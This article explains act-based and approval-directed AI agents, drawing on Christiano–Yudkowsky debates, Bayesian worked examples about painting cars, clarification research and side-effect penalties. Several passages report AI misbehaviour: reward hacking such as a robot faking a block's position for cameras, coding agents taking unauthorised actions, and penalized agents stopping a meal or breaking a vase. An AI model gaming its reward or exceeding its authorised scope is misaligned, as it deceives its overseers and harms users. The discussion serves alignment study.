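# Act-based agents: inferring which steps a user would approve of

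## What an act-based agent is

An act-based agent is an AI system that chooses each action by predicting what its user would think of it, instead of working towards a long-term goal of its own. The user is the person who instructs the agent and on whose behalf it acts. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed the main version of the idea in 2014 and wrote about it for several years.

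Suppose a user tells an agent to paint all the cars pink. If the agent treats the instruction as a goal, it looks for the plan that ends with the most pink cars. It ignores anything the instruction leaves out, such as who owns the cars, what the paint costs, or who is standing in the way, unless somebody adds it to the goal. An act-based agent instead treats the instruction as evidence about its user, and chooses each step by guessing whether the user would approve of it. The user would probably approve of the agent checking the price of pink paint, but probably not of it breaking into a garage. The number of pink cars still matters, but only as one of the things the user would weigh in judging a step.

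The example comes from an exchange on Arbital, a reference website where writers on alignment published articles and debated them in the comments. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how to build an AI that people could trust to paint every car on Earth pink and do nothing else. He had in mind a "task-based" system, which carries out limited, short-term jobs for its users and does not make long-term plans of its own. He listed what such a system would need, from an abort button to a refusal to use poisonous paint. Christiano replied in an undated comment that an act-based AI would treat the instruction as evidence about "what individual steps the user would approve of", and that most of the items on Yudkowsky's list would be further considerations in the user's judgement.

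Yudkowsky's task-based system still has a goal, though a small and limited one, and the first requirement on his list is a way to identify that goal to the machine. Christiano's agent has no goal of that kind to identify, so the two men were not disagreeing about the size of the job.

### Rewards and outcomes

The motivation for act-based agents starts with a defect in reinforcement learning, the usual way of training agents. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a number called the reward. The rule it uses to choose actions based on observations is its policy. In current systems the policy is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training runs the policy many times and adjusts those numbers so that the actions that led to high reward become more likely. The designer decides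 what earns reward, and the program learns a way to earn it without being shown how to do the job.

Designers often use an outcome-based reward, which is computed from what happened after the agent acted, such as whether the program won the game, the code passed its tests, or forty cars are now pink. These rewards are convenient because the designer doesn't need to know how to do the task. A weak chess player can write a program that gives a reward of 1 for checkmate and 0 for anything else, and the policy may learn moves that person would never have found. Standard methods also pass credit backwards in time, so a sacrifice on move 12 gets some of the credit for a win on move 40.

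The same freedom lets the policy find behaviour nobody wanted. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of an agent that exploits a bug in its training simulator, and argues that an agent can tell such a trick from a good solution only if it understands what its user intended.

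In another comment, under Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Christiano described a physical example from Chelsea Finn, a robotics researcher. Her group demonstrated a task to a robot (putting a block into a slot, as he remembered it), trained the robot to recognise success, and then trained it to produce whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot. The trick stopped working when the researchers gave the system information about the position of the robot's joints. Christiano said that the case does not show the full difficulty of the problem, which seems right, since anyone in the room could see where the block was. The pink-cars counterpart, on Yudkowsky's page, is an agent that paints the cars white and puts them under a pink light because white paint is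 cheaper.

### Hugh and Arthur

Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of Christiano's original essay, describes an agent called Arthur and a human called Hugh, who is the overseer, the person who rates the agent's actions. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano calls behaviour that follows this rule "approval-directed", in contrast with goal-directed behaviour.

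He also describes what a program for it might look like in the easy case where the builder already has a system that can assign probabilities to sentences in ordinary language. For each possible action, the program uses that system to estimate how Hugh would rate the action on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to settle on an answer. The program then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

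The ratings in this procedure are hypothetical. Because Hugh doesn't have to rate each move himself, one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and he can "think" for hours about a decision that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second. The imagined Hugh can also have powerful computers, a staff of assistants and even the benefit of hindsight. But if he rates a step after learning how it turned out, his rating starts to resemble an outcome-based reward. Approval is clearly distinct from outcome-based reward only if the overseer rates each step without seeing what it led to.

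Arthur still needs to learn what Hugh would say, so somebody has to supply real examples. Christiano illustrates this with a small case. He had recently written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation, using a crude rule that worked poorly. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his label. The function could then have used that model to decide when to use A, when to use B, and when to ask him for more labels.

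An approval-directed agent takes account of consequences by predicting Hugh's judgement of them. Christiano advises Hugh to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences, and Arthur predicts those ratings. Arthur has no reason to take a step that Hugh would rate badly, even if it would have later benefits that Hugh cannot see. Christiano acknowledges early in the essay that Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the result. In chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think are good, even if other moves are better.

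The word "expected" in the rule also matters, because Arthur will often be unsure what Hugh would say. Christiano imagines Arthur in front of a bridge. Arthur thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else. Then driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives across despite the risk. Hugh can avoid this by rating the crossing highly only when Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. He can also base his ratings on the stakes, giving a very low rating to a wrong crossing and a slightly low one to needless caution. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both. Arthur's behavior therefore depends on how Hugh rates actions as well as on the rule.

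### Three designs

Approval-directed agents are the main kind of act-based agent but not the only one. In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano put three designs under one heading and named the heading "act-based", a term he credits to Yudkowsky:

- **Approval-directed agents** take the action the user would most approve of.
- **Imitation learners** take the action the user would tell them to take.
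- **Narrow value learners** take the action the user would prefer them to take.

The three agents differ in what they have to predict. Suppose the task is to arrange an appointment for Tuesday. An approval-directed agent considers several possible emails and predicts how the user would rate sending each one. An imitation learner predicts which email the user would dictate, or would write in the agent's place (Christiano uses both ideas), and sends it without needing ratings for the alternatives. A narrow value learner infers what the user wants and picks an email that serves that goal.

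Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, also by Christiano, is the source of the appointment example and describes that last design in more detail. The narrow learner learns that the user wants a meeting on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone. If the user is a programmer, it learns that they want to fix a particular bug without introducing new problems. It may correct mistakes that the user would recognise as mistakes, but it does not pursue wildly different short-term goals on the basis of a theory about what would be best for the user's life. An ambitious value learner, by contrast, learns what the user wants in the very long run, well enough to carry on after the user's death, and along the way it might pursue aims over months or years that the user would never have chosen.

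All three act-based designs work from what Christiano calls the user's short-term instrumental preferences. A preference is instrumental when the user wants something, such as the appointment email, as a means to something else. The agent helps with the means and leaves the choice of goals to the user. All three designs therefore have only as much foresight as the user, which Christiano calls a fundamental drawback but also the reason he expects them to be robust to certain errors.

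Act-based agents differ in how goal-directed they are, though. An imitation learner doesn't pursue goals in the ordinary sense. A narrow value learner does, and Christiano allows that once it has learned the user's instrumental goals, it might pursue them "using all of its ingenuity". His examples of those goals include acquiring resources and remaining in effective control of the AI systems one deploys. An agent that pursues resources for someone in this way is much closer to the goal-directed machine than one that predicts what Hugh would say about the next email.

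### Narrow and broad preferences

How short-term does a preference have to be before an agent that serves it counts as act-based? Christiano raised the question himself and did not claim to have the answer. His illustration, in the essay that introduced the term, is a machine choosing a move in a game of chess. The person it plays for has preferences at several distances from the move:

- about the move itself (castling looks best);
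- about what the move leads to on the board (not losing the bishop);
- about the game (winning it);
- about what winning would bring at once (people respecting the person's research team);
- about the distant future (living a fulfilling life).

These preferences are listed from narrow to broad, but even narrower ones are possible. A person can have preferences about individual steps of the thinking that produces a move. In the essay on approval-directed agents, for example, Hugh rates a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of the move it chooses.

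At the ends of the scale, an agent that castles because its user would approve of castling is clearly act-based, and one that tries to secure its user a fulfilling life clearly is not. "Don't lose the bishop" is harder to classify, because it can be one of the user's reasons for liking or disliking a move, or a small goal that a machine could pursue for twenty moves. Christiano wrote that there is clearly a difference between act-based agents and traditional rational agents, but that "it's not entirely clear what the key difference is". Many things change along the scale at once, and he could not say at which point errors stop being harmless or learning stops being feasible. He had also conceded, in the essay about Hugh and Arthur, that the two ways of choosing would recommend the same rules of thumb in many cases, perhaps most, because people deciding what a program should do next very often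 start by asking what the end result should be.

These terms changed meaning over the following years. By June 2017, Christiano was describing an act-based agent in *Corrigibility* as one that considers our short-term preferences, including our preference that it let us correct it and switch it off. Wei Dai, a regular participant in these discussions, recorded the change in *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, which was in circulation by October 2019. (IDA, iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's later scheme for using weaker agents to help train stronger ones.) As Dai understood it, "act-based" had originally meant a simpler sort of AI that tries to do the same kind of action a human would, but most people later used it for an AI that serves someone's short-term preferences on reflection. Dai remarked that this no longer seemed particularly act-based. Christiano had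 also stopped equating "narrow" with "short-term", which he had done in the chess passage.

A user's preference "on reflection" is what they would want to happen next if they had a long time to think about it. A commenter under Dai's list explained the phrase with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. Its long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move its network suggests before any search, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after an enormous search through possible continuations. An agent that serves short-term preferences on reflection may overrule what its user says at the moment if it judges that the user would say something else after more thought. Arthur could already do this, because he goes by the rating Hugh would give after considering an action at length, rather than by Hugh's first reaction.

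## A worked example: what "paint all the cars pink" says about each step

Christiano's comment on Arbital does not spell out how an agent gets from the sentence "paint all the cars pink" to a judgement about a particular step. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is a natural way to fill the gap. Let w stand for a hypothesis about the user's standards, that is, about how highly the user would rate each possible step, and let u stand for the instruction. The agent starts with a prior, P(w), which is its belief about what people in the user's position usually want. It also needs a likelihood, P(u | w), which is the probability that a user with standards w would have chosen those words. Together they give the agent's belief once it has the instruction:

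P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) × P(w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The agent computes this product for every hypothesis and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It then averages the ratings that the hypotheses predict for each available step, giving more probable hypotheses more weight, and takes the step with the highest average.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the same formula to a different kind of instruction, the reward function that an engineer writes for a robot. In the example, the engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind when she writes the reward, and the robot later meets lava. A reward that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's lava-free maps, so her leaving lava out is no evidence that she doesn't mind it. In a simulated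 grid, a robot that followed the reward as written drove into the lava, while one that reasoned about what Alice might have meant avoided it. The second robot did worse in a harder version, where it saw the terrain only through the output of a classifier.

An omission sometimes carries information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the sentence "some of the apples are red", which people usually take to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" could easily have said so. Alice could not have mentioned lava so easily, because she never thought of it. The agent represents this difference in the likelihood P(u | w), which depends on what else the speaker might have said.

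### The customer's car

This example and its numbers are invented. A garage owner tells an agent to paint all the cars pink while a customer's car is on the lot. The agent considers whether the owner's standards exclude or include customers' cars. Its prior for "exclude" is 95%, because people seldom repaint other people's property. An owner who excludes them might use these exact words 40% of the time and otherwise say "our cars" or "the fleet", while an owner who includes them might use these words 80% of the time. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 for "exclude" and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for "include", so the probability p that customers' cars are excluded is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.04), or about 0.9.

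Suppose the owner had said "all the cars, every last one on the lot". Perhaps 4% of the excluding owners would say this, compared with 50% of the including owners. The products become 0.038 and 0.025, and p falls to about 0.6.

| Step | Rating if excluded | Rating if included | Expected rating | At p = 0.9 | At p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the car | 0 | 1 | 1 − p | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Leave it | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.7p | 0.93 | 0.72 |
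| Ask the owner | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Leaving the car unpainted by mistake gets 0.3 because the job is unfinished but nothing is ruined. Asking gets 0.8 under both hypotheses because it leads to the right result but interrupts the owner. The agent therefore asks when p is between 0.2 and about 0.71, as at p = 0.6, and leaves the car alone when p is higher, as at p = 0.9. It paints without asking only if p is below 0.2, for instance because the owner mentioned that morning that the customer had ordered a pink respray.

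Instead of averaging over these beliefs, an agent can choose the plan with the best worst case, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot do. They point out that a robot that maximises its expected reward behaves exactly as if the average reward were the true one, so its uncertainty makes no difference to its plan. (In the garage, uncertainty matters because the agent can ask.) The worst cases in the garage are 0 for painting, 0.3 for leaving and 0.8 for asking, so a worst-case agent would ask about the customer's car even if it were 99.9% sure of the answer, and the owner would soon get tired of the questions.

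### A reward that counts pink cars

By contrast, an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every pink car paints the customer's car at every value of p, because painting it adds 1 to the agent's total and leaving it adds nothing. The agent also has no reason to ask the owner, because no answer would change the count.

The designer can add a penalty of 5 for every customer's car the agent paints. This takes one line of code and no model of the owner's opinions, and the agent now leaves the car alone. But p still plays no part in the choice, so the agent leaves the car alone even if the customer has paid for a pink respray, and it still doesn't ask. The designer can add an exception for paid resprays, and then rules for the neighbour's van and the windscreens, but somebody has to think of each one in advance and find a way to detect it. If the penalty depends on a register of customers' cars, the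 agent will paint any car missing from the register. A general penalty for changing things would need less foresight, and the next section discusses such penalties.

An outcome-based agent can do better than this if the designer treats the reward as uncertain. Suppose painting the car is worth 1 if the owner wanted it and −5 if not, and the agent has to estimate which is true. The agent then has to weigh p, and has a reason to ask the owner. The example therefore supports treating the instruction as evidence rather than as a fixed goal, but it doesn't show that rating steps is better than scoring outcomes. Those two methods differ only when a step looks better or worse to the owner than it turns out to be, which doesn't happen in this example.

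### When asking is worth the interruption

In his Arbital essay on approval-directed agents, Christiano suggests that the overseer, Hugh, can prevent deep misunderstandings by approving of the decision "consult Hugh". He adds that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make the agent consult him even if it knows what he wants, so that it also asks when it only believes it knows. In the garage, the owner would do this by giving asking a higher rating. If the customer's car were a valuable antique and the owner rated asking at 0.95, the agent would ask even at p = 0.9.

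*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) used the same form of calculation for a Microsoft program called LookOut, which read the email a person had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. The paper plotted the expected values of acting, asking and doing nothing as three straight lines against that probability. Asking is usually better than an unwanted action and worse than a wanted one, so it has the highest expected value in the middle of the range, between two thresholds, which are 0.2 and 0.71 in the garage example. Horvitz also noted that the thresholds change with circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, so the program should be surer before it acts.

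Calculating the value of the missing information gives the same answer. If the agent knew the owner's standards, it could always earn a rating of 1. At p = 0.6 its best guess earns 0.72, a shortfall of 0.28, so a question with a penalty of 0.2 is worth asking. At p = 0.9 the shortfall is only 0.07, so the question isn't worth asking. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes this rule for agents built on language models. The agent estimates how much each possible question would improve the decision, subtracts a fixed penalty per question, and acts when no question has a positive result. The agent might learn a lot about the owner by asking why they like pink, but the question fails this test and wastes the owner's time if every answer leads to the same step.

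Whether to ask depends largely on how much the owner minds being interrupted. If the interruption lowers the owner's rating of a question from 1 to 1 − c, asking is the best step only when p lies between c and 1 − c/0.7. The range shrinks as c grows and disappears at about 0.41, so the agent should never put this question to an owner who would rate it below about 0.59. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) assumes that users differ in how much they mind interruptions and that the agent doesn't know this in advance. It therefore reports the quality of the work and the demands on the user separately, along with how much weight a user would have to give those demands to be indifferent between two agents.

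*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) implements the idea in a program called REVOIR. It treats the choice between asking and acting as an assistance game, in which the user and the agent share a reward but only the user knows what it depends on. REVOIR uses a language model to propose several guesses at the user's intent and to score how well each guess fits the conversation. It then simulates answers to a possible question and asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

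On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did slightly better than an agent that always asked. However, language models played the users in these tests, and a real garage owner may be harder for a language model to predict than another language model is.

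Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried a version of a question-answering task in which the user could correct the agent after it acted, and REVOIR often concluded that asking had no benefit over acting and waiting for a correction. The same thing can happen in the garage. If the agent wrongly leaves a car unpainted, the owner can easily fix this by pointing at it at the end of the day and saying "that one too". If this raises the rating for wrongly leaving the car from 0.3 to 0.75, the expected rating of leaving becomes 0.75 + 0.25p, and asking is not the single best step at any value of p. Pink paint is much harder to take back, so the possibility of correction strengthens only the case for leaving the car.

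People don't seem to follow the formula very closely. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to imagine situations such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Some other scenarios involved more serious mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask a question. The rating rose by about 20 points when there was any doubt about what the friend meant, but more doubt didn't raise it further. A more serious mistake added only four or five points. These ratings look more like a simple habit of asking when unsure than the rational trade-off between uncertainty and the seriousness of a mistake that Tsvilodub and colleagues see in their results. In support of their reading, participants did become steadily less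 willing to act as doubt increased.

Language models often don't have that habit. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer them, and ask even less when given retrieved documents. In the garage example, a model may be able to tell that p is about 0.6 and still act as if it were 0.9. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark on which agents tended to make up a missing detail instead of asking for it. Telling a model to ask is not enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. More reasoning may make this worse, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

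### Paint, light and equipment

The owner's exact words mattered for the customer's car, but for many other steps the instruction provides almost no evidence about what the owner would approve of. One worry on Yudkowsky's Arbital page is that the agent will use poisonous paint because it is cheaper. An owner who minds about poison would give the order in the same words as one who doesn't, so the likelihoods are equal and the instruction doesn't change the agent's belief, which comes entirely from its prior knowledge of people.

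That knowledge can be very rough. Suppose an owner who minds would rate the poisonous paint 0 and the safe paint 1, while an owner who doesn't mind would rate the poisonous paint 1 and the safe paint 0.9 because of the price. The agent should then buy the safe paint if it thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the owner minds. Christiano similarly writes in Arbital's *Act based agents* that the vaguest understanding of humans is enough to guess that the user would not approve of being killed.

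Prior knowledge also helps with a weakness that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit in their robot. The robot avoids anything the reward might have left out, so it avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as lava. With a prior that includes some ordinary facts about people, it can tell the two apart.

By contrast, the main evidence against using white paint under a pink light is the instruction itself. An owner who only wanted the cars to look pink would have had little reason to say "paint". Prior knowledge also counts against it, because people drive their cars out of the garage and away from the pink light. Context could still reverse the conclusion. If the owner is a film director who needs the cars for one scene in a studio, they may approve of coloured light as a shortcut.

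Buying equipment falls somewhere in between. The order implies that the owner accepts some expense, since nobody can paint a row of cars without paint, but the agent has to judge how much is acceptable from what it knows about garages and budgets. Under a rule on Yudkowsky's list, the agent should query the user before it takes on any new resources. An act-based agent has no such rule. It would probably buy a $15 roll of masking tape without asking, because almost any owner would approve. A $4,000 spray booth would be worth asking about, because the owner is much more likely to object. Yudkowsky's rule is easier to check, but an agent following it asks more silly questions. The act-based approach avoids some of those questions but depends on the agent having sensible beliefs about money.

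*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the words and the context each contribute. Its system, CLIPS, observes a simulated person act and then give an instruction. In one scene, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant must infer that this means three of each. CLIPS considers every possible goal, computes plans for reaching it, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to say those words if they had that plan.

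In a puzzle about keys and locked doors, CLIPS gave the person's true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both words and actions, 0.55 with words alone and 0.31 with actions alone. Its judgements about the goal had a correlation of 0.93 with those of 100 human participants. These were small worlds, with four possible goals in the key puzzle. CLIPS checks every possible goal, a method that stops working when there are many more. It also could not ask questions. CLIPS acts to achieve the goal it infers, so it is more like Christiano's narrow value learner than an approval-directed agent.

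There is some evidence that agents in practical use rely on the wording of their instructions more than they should. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely list which actions are off-limits, so an agent has to work out the limits from context. Its benchmark gives coding agents harmless tasks and records whether they do things nobody authorised. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) took unauthorised actions in 0.0% of cases when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. The survey suggests that the agent was matching the sentence about scope instead of inferring the limits of the task. Such an agent would leave the customer's car alone if the owner mentioned it, but might well paint it if the owner didn't.

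### Where the inference is weak

The procedure works best for typical users, since its prior comes from them. At p = 0.9, if the agent's beliefs are accurate, one owner in ten wanted the customer's car painted, but the agent leaves it unpainted without asking. This is the right policy on average, but users with unusual standards are repeatedly the ones affected by its mistakes.

Corrections can help. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows how a robot can treat many kinds of behaviour as evidence about what a person wants, including comparisons, demonstrations, pushing the robot away and switching it off. An owner who points at the unpainted car gives this kind of evidence, and the agent should start the next job with a different prior. But Bayes' rule can only shift belief between hypotheses the agent already has, so if the agent gives the owner's real standards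 a probability of zero, no amount of evidence will raise that probability.

A related problem arises when the user deliberately overrides custom. With the ratings above, the agent paints the customer's car only if p falls below 0.2. Its prior odds are 19 to 1 against the owner wanting this, so it needs words that are 76 times more likely to come from an owner who includes the car than from one who doesn't. "Paint the customer's car too, he asked for it" easily meets that threshold. If the prior odds were 999 to 1 against, the words would need to be almost 4,000 times more likely. People misspeak, and agents misread them, more often than once in 4,000 sentences, so a single order could never be enough.

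That caution is welcome if the order is to use poisonous paint on a school bus, but much less welcome to a licensed restorer of antique cars who uses lead paint every week and has to confirm it each time. Developers can avoid this problem by having the agent treat an explicit order as sufficient authorisation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses this rule in its grading. If a user tells an agent to delete the tests, the graders treat the deletion as authorised, whether or not it was wise. An agent that follows this rule obeys the restorer without asking for confirmation, but it also carries out orders that a user misspoke.

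The last weakness is that every step of a plan can look fine when the plan as a whole does not. Suppose the garage has 40 cars, paint costs $30 per car, and the owner would spend at most $600 on the whole job. If the owner rates each purchase on its own, each looks reasonable, and the bill comes to $1,200. Showing the owner the running total stops the spending at $600, but by then only 20 of the cars are pink, which the owner may like less than either a pink fleet or an untouched one. To prevent this, the owner would have had to object before the agent bought the first tin, which requires knowing what the agent would do afterwards.

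Christiano claims in the essay on approval-directed agents that if Hugh is coherent, individual steps he rates highly will lead to overall behaviour he would approve of. The garage example doesn't contradict this, because a coherent Hugh would have given the first tin a low rating. But coherence is a demanding condition, because Hugh has to foresee where each step is leading, and for that he needs to know the agent's plan as well as its next action.

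Small unrequested changes can also add up to a problem when there is no budget to exceed. Under the grading rules for coding agents, an accumulation of independent unrequested changes is itself a fault, although some small ones are acceptable, such as tidying a file the agent was already editing. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* describes the more general problem of how a user can check that a whole plan is acceptable by asking further questions about it. An act-based agent could handle the garage's budget without a new mechanism, because "show the owner the full plan and its price before buying anything" is itself a step that most owners would rate highly. The owner then has to find any problems by reading the plan, which is easy for 40 tins of paint but much harder for a plan with thousands of different steps.

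## Side effects: learned from approval or built in

A designer who wants an agent to paint the cars and leave everything else alone can either build in that restraint or have the agent learn it from what people approve of. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about which to try first.

### What "just" means

Most of the requirements on Yudkowsky's Arbital page spell out what "just" means in "just paint the damn cars pink". The AI should not paint everything in the world pink to be sure of including every car. It should not shoot people who stand between it and a car, or run them over by accident. Its abort button has to stop both the AI and any tiny self-copying machines it has built to do the painting. It should acquire no more resources than the job requires. Three of the research problems on the page are about how to get this restraint without listing every possible harm.

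A low-impact agent tries to avoid all large side effects, including the bad ones. Arbital's *Low impact* suggests that this could work because "large" may have a simple definition. A complete list of bad changes would be long and easy to get wrong, since which changes are bad depends on everything people care about. A list of forbidden changes also fails once the agent becomes able to change something that isn't on it.

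Mild optimization means doing the job reasonably well and then stopping. A modest goal isn't enough to ensure this. In an example from Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an agent scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, so it may take extreme measures to make sure a car is pink. Jessica Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, would pick at random from, say, the top 1% of the outcomes it could expect, rather than aim for the best one.

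A conservative concept is a simple rule that fits the agent's examples and covers as little else as possible. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not, "odd numbers" fits, but "odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative. An agent that learned "painting a car" this way would use paint much like the paint in its examples, and would avoid poisonous paint even if nobody had shown it an example of poisonous paint. The rule has to apply to the objects, not to images of them. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* points out that a poisonous burrito and a safe one can look identical on camera.

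### The case for learning

Christiano thought the user would weigh most of the items on the list when judging a step, so he wanted a human to reject plans with huge side effects and the agent to learn from those rejections to avoid such effects. An overseer can rate running somebody over poorly without defining "impact", and the agent then needs no separate rule about bystanders.

He gave several reasons for starting with learning. How hard each problem is to learn is an empirical question, and he thought that he and Yudkowsky might agree on that even though they expected different answers. Learning also makes vague problems precise, because researchers can set and score a task like "get a high rating from this overseer in this environment" without first settling what "low impact" means. Learning methods will improve, so he thought researchers should work now on whatever learning can't address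 and postpone the rest. Finally, he wrote that hand-coding has a poor record compared with learning. It seemed to him that agents should learn even probabilistic reasoning for themselves.

Starting by building things in seemed "weird" to Christiano, but he didn't rule out doing some of it later. Once researchers had set everything up as a learning problem, they could look for the parts that were both difficult and important, and perhaps solve those by hand.

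The record of hand-coding is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes mostly from tasks where everyone can see the score. If an overseer doesn't notice a side effect, the rating stays the same and the agent can't learn to avoid it. Christiano's answer also fits mild optimization poorly, since mild optimization concerns how hard the agent searches as well as what it does. The more steps an approval-directed agent considers, the more likely it is to find one whose predicted rating is too high. The user could rate the search too, as Hugh does for the chess program, but that is much more work than rating the purchase of a tin of paint.

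Yudkowsky replied that he was mainly worried about whether anyone could test the disagreement before a failure would be fatal. If simple learning systems misbehaved, Christiano could say that better prediction would fix the problem, and he might be right, but the fix might come too late. If small systems seemed to learn the concept perfectly, Yudkowsky could object that the test problems were too similar to the training problems, so the test had missed the part that matters. He also cared more than Christiano about understanding how a system works before relying on it, though he didn't oppose trying both approaches in parallel.

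His worry about testing also applies to built-in restraint. Arbital describes a penalty on the number of things an agent affects, which might work while the agent has a crude picture of the world in which most actions affect very little. A more capable agent might realise that every action slightly affects everything. All its actions would then get the same maximum penalty, so the penalty would no longer influence its choices. A designer who had tested the penalty only on the cruder agent would not have seen this problem.

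The two men also argued about conservative concepts, using the example of an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. Christiano (2016) felt hopeless about relying on the AI to extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as intended. He was more optimistic if people had a judge that could tell, given enough time, whether something was a burrito. An agent that could learn what is *definitely* a burrito would then get high ratings by making one, so nobody would need to build in conservatism.

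Yudkowsky asked about poisons that the judge's builders didn't know about. Christiano replied that the judge could evaluate the steps of a plan before the agent took them, and could inspect the agent's computations. Checking only about 1% of cases would also let it use 50 times the agent's resources. He still called this the biggest open problem for his approach. So learning replaces the problem of defining a safe burrito with that of building a good enough judge, and Christiano's case depends on the judge being easier to build.

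### A penalty for lost options

The best-known attempts to build in low impact subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the form

total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task and s is the state of the world after the agent acts. The baseline s′ is a state for comparison, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far s departs from the baseline, and β sets how much this matters. Their measure, relative reachability, is

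d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x of the world. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't, so d is the share of all possible states that the agent has put out of reach.

In an invented example, a lot holds two of the owner's cars, a customer's car and a neighbour's van. Each car is either unpainted or pink, and the van is either clean or splashed with paint, so there are 16 possible states. Nobody can remove the paint. Painting the first car makes 8 of these states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5β. Painting the second makes 4 more unreachable, for a penalty of 0.25β, and painting the third makes 2 more unreachable, for a penalty of 0.125β.

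An agent that earns 1 per pink car therefore gets 3 − 0.875β for painting all three. At β = 3 that is 0.375, more than it gets for painting none, one or two. If β is above about 3.4, the agent does best by painting nothing. No value of β makes it paint the owner's two cars and leave the customer's alone, because the formula treats all the cars alike and each additional car adds a smaller penalty.

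The penalty protects the van better. At β = 3, splashing it after painting the cars would bring a further penalty of about 0.19 and no reward, so the agent will cover the van if doing so lowers its score by less than 0.19. (If the splash came first, the penalty would be 1.5.) The penalty protects things that the reward leaves out, but in this example it can't correct a reward for the wrong thing.

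### Sushi, vases and boxes

Researchers have tested these penalties mainly in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds where the agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues designed theirs to expose particular bad incentives. They scored each agent from 0 (the unwanted behaviour) to 1 (the best possible performance), using a measure the agent never saw.

In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. An agent with no side-effect penalty scored 0.8. An agent with a relative reachability penalty, measured against the starting state, took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. Eating is irreversible, so the agent could keep the environment close to its starting state by preventing the meal.

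In another world, a vase sits on a moving belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking it off. The obvious repair, which compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, caused a different failure here. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline at every later step. Under the version that gives lower values to longer routes, the agent collected its reward, then put the vase back on the belt and let it break. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in this world. The penalty therefore caused most of the harm in both cases.

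The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized only once for each change. The comparison must also include later effects, since otherwise the agent could put a vase on a conveyor belt that later breaks it and receive no penalty.

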